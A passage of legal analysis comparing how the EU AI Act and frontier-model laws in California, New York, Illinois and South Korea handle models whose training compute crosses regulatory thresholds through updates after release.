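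With a lower threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, the example model would have been in the class from its first day on the market, and models that nobody has trained for years would enter the class as soon as the change took effect. Their providers would at least have some warning, because the three-month period for objections comes before the change. The Commission could avoid most of these problems by putting transitional rules in the delegated act.

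Raising the threshold in 2027 would probably not excuse a provider's failure to send a notice due in 2026. The duty existed at the time, and the later change does not alter what the provider knew when it approved its training plan.

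## How American and South Korean laws treat training after release

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea also regulate AI models by training compute. Their threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a company can likewise cross it by continuing to train a released model. These laws avoid the difficulties caused by the AI Act's wording, but they still have those that come with any compute threshold.

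President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the US government, according to SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the threshold in their own laws.

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 February 2027 after 9 × 10^25 operations of training. It releases an updated version on the first of each month from March to July, and each update adds 4 × 10^24 operations. The total is 9.8 × 10^25 for the April version, 1.02 × 10^26 for the May version and 1.1 × 10^26 for the July version. In the EU, the model would be in the stricter class from its release, at nine times the threshold. Under the other four laws, the May version would be the first above the threshold.

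### One counting rule in three states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the first training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications".

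Under that clause, training after release counts, with no cut-off date, so the May version is a frontier model. The point is uncertain in the EU only because of drafting. EU lawyers have to argue it from a recital, and one more sentence in Article 51 would have settled it.

The word "material" is slightly ambiguous. Continued pre-training on recent news is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, so the clause covers it only if it is an "other material modification". A company that did this training in hundreds of tiny steps might claim that no single step was material. That claim is weak if the steps together add more than a fifth to the original compute, but the clause has no express rule for adding them up.

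New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed the amendments that gave it its present form, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill also required compute costs above $100 million, but the final version uses California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. The cost test would have been awkward for continual training because coverage could have depended on the price of chip time. The May version takes about 72 million chip-hours on H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, so it would have passed $100 million only if the company paid more than about $1.40 per chip-hour.

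Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, has the same counting clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

None of these laws has an equivalent of the Commission's annex on synthetic data, teacher models and discarded runs, or of its 30% margin for error. With a 30% error, the February model's true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, so it might have been a frontier model from the start. Clearer drafting could settle what to include in the total, but the measurement error would remain.

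| Question | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does training after release count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under a draft notice |
| Does an expected crossing trigger anything? | Possibly, because a developer's intentions count | Possibly, and a large developer may have to register | Less likely, because the definition omits intentions | No express rule |
| Does the government get a notice? | Not of the crossing | Large developers register, but not each model | As in New York | The developer submits its risk-management results |
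| Do the duties reach earlier versions? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |

### Publishing a report with the new version

In all three states, the main duty is tied to a model's release. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), California requires the developer to post a report on its website before making a new frontier model available. A substantially modified version of an existing frontier model also needs a report. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the developer publish "before, or concurrently with" the release, so in the example the report is due by 1 May 2027.

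The May version fits this rule slightly awkwardly, because it has to count as a "new frontier model" even though customers will see it as a routine update. It can't count as a modified version of an existing frontier model, because the April version was not a frontier model. A developer could object that "new" means built from scratch, but then no duty would apply to a model that crossed the threshold through updates, and the clause that counts later training would have very little effect.

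The definition of "deploy" supports this reading, because it covers making a frontier model available to a third party and isn't limited to a product's first release. The release of the May version therefore sets a new date, so the American laws avoid the problem in the EU Code of Practice, where deadlines passed before the model crossed the compute threshold.

The total passes 10^26 in the middle of April, while the new weights are still on the company's servers. No publication duty arises for those two weeks. But large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models, and these could cover the unreleased weights. In New York and Illinois, the summaries are due every three months by default.

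How much a company has to publish depends on its revenue. A "large frontier developer", which is one that had more than $500 million in revenue with its affiliates in the previous calendar year, must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any part outside evaluators played. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact it. In New York and Illinois, the penalties for failing to publish apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that crossed the threshold and published nothing would break the law but face no fine under those provisions.

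The June and July versions need new reports only if they are "substantially modified", a term the statutes don't define. New York requires a large developer to describe its own test for substantial modification in its frontier AI framework, the published document on how it manages catastrophic risk. Illinois requires the same from 2028.

The laws don't rule out comparing each version only with the one before. A developer that did this would find about 4% more compute every month and might never publish again. New York can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the developer's own framework, which gives the company a reason to write a vague test. Any law that covers a continually trained model has to set a point of comparison or let the developer choose one. The Commission has the same problem in deciding when a safety report needs an update.

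### Intending to cross

California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. If the company approved all five updates before the February release, it may have been a frontier developer from that day.

The definition is somewhat circular, since a model only becomes a frontier model once someone has trained it with more than 10^26 operations. But the words about starting and intending would have no purpose if a developer had to cross the threshold first. They fit a single large run whose total is planned in advance better than a case where the company decides on more training after a first run ended below the threshold.

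The earlier date changes little for a small developer, because the report and the duty to report incidents both require an actual frontier model. A large developer would need a framework earlier. In New York it would also have to register, because it may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. If New York's regulator decided that the company had been developing a frontier model since 1 February, the penalty for the 89 days until the May release would be $89,000. But most companies with that much revenue and a model of this size have probably already registered because of a larger model.

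The definition of a frontier developer in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves out "intends to use". It covers a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model with enough compute. Under this definition, the company would have a better argument that it was not a frontier developer in February, whatever its plans.

Intention is a narrower test than the EU's foreseeability standard. If a company approves updates one month at a time and the May update crosses the threshold, the company arguably doesn't intend to cross until it approves that update, even if it could foresee the crossing in February. Any rule that takes effect before the crossing has to address such plans. A duty that starts with a release is much easier to date, but it gives the authorities no advance warning.

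### Registration without a notice for each model

None of the three states requires a developer to tell the government that a particular model has passed 10^26. The New York statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people, but it does not have to name a model or give a compute total. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes. From 1 January 2027, Illinois requires a similar statement, renewed every year.

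A registered company therefore has nothing new to file when its second or third model crosses the threshold. Officials would learn of the crossing from the report on the company's website, which need not include the amount of compute. They would have to infer from the report's existence that the company considers the model a frontier model.

The EU's notification rule is much more useful for a regulator that wants to track models near the threshold, but it creates most of the difficulties with deadlines and foresight. New York could move closer to the EU rule without a new statute, because its law lets the regulator consider additional reporting requirements.

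### The February version after May

In May, some customers may still be using the February version, whose weights took only 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The American laws probably don't apply to that version. They count the modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the earlier model is separate, with its own lower total. They also have no equivalent of the Commission's lifecycle rule, which is the main reason to think the EU's duties apply to old versions.

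The argument isn't conclusive, because the same laws refer to a modified "version" of an existing frontier model, so two sets of weights can sometimes count as one model. But that phrase applies to versions of a model already above the threshold, and does not make an older version count as above it.

If the February version caused a disaster in June 2027, the company would probably have no duty to report it as a critical safety incident. If the May version caused it, the company would have 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois. Illinois sensibly addresses part of this gap by encouraging, but not requiring, developers to report incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. The EU has no comparable provision for models just below its own threshold.

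### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 requires operators of the most powerful AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its lifecycle, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

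Compute is only one of three conditions a model must meet under South Korean law. The model must also use the most advanced AI technology and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights. The May version would meet the compute condition, but by 2027 it could be far behind the leading models and fail the technology condition. South Korean law would then not cover it, whereas the EU would place it in the stricter class by default and its provider would have to argue for its removal.

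The details of the count are in a notice that was still a draft on 24 August 2026. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a response from a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, quotes the main provisions. The total covers "any training-related computation", including data pre-processing and fine-tuning, so the updates from March onwards should count. A company may leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to improving the AI's capabilities.

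That exception could matter a good deal for a model whose training continues after release. If 1.1 × 10^25 of the operations added by July only taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the company could argue that the total was 9.9 × 10^25 and never crossed the threshold. The EU and the American states would count that training, since it changes the weights or is fine-tuning. The Korean exception avoids penalising safety work, but much fine-tuning improves both safety and capability, and BSA has some reason to complain that the draft does not define a "substantial contribution".

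The ministry's first draft of the notice, from September 2025, set deadlines for submitting results. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, results were due three months after confirmation, one month after a material change or a new risk, and once a year after that. A company that confirmed on 1 May that its model met all three conditions would have to make its first submission by the start of August. If each release counted as a material change, a company with monthly releases would then face a new deadline every month. Like the American rules, the Korean rules would then need to define what makes an update material.

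Fines under South Korea's Framework Act are low. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) puts the maximum at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for failures such as ignoring a corrective order, and describes plans for a grace period. The firm also lists the timing of the compute assessment among the subjects of the ministry's draft guidelines.

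### When another company adds the last part

Now suppose the company stops at 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company takes the weights and trains them with another 2 × 10^25. The modified model has had 1.1 × 10^26 operations of training, but neither company has used more than 10^26.

Under South Korea's draft, an operator that brings another company's AI within Article 32 through a "substantial modification" takes on all the duties, including assessing risks from the original training. BSA objects that this operator knows the least about how the model was built, while the original developer has no duties because its own model stays below the threshold. BSA would limit the operator's duties to risks from its own changes. That is fair to the operator, but it would leave nobody responsible for assessing the risks of the original model.

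In California and New York, possibly nobody is responsible for a model that crosses the threshold only when one company's original training is added to a second company's further training. The model is a frontier model if the original run counts. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute, and on a literal reading neither company meets that definition. A regulator could argue that the second company does, because the required amount expressly includes the original run. Both readings are plausible. The EU's one-third criterion leaves a similar gap.

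An earlier amendment from the Illinois General Assembly would have excluded the original developer when an unaffiliated person modified its frontier model, and would have covered the modifier if that person met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version". The final act omits both provisions. South Korea's rules may change, because a working group that the ministry set up in March 2026 is reviewing which companies should bear the Article 32 duties and whether cumulative compute is still the right test.
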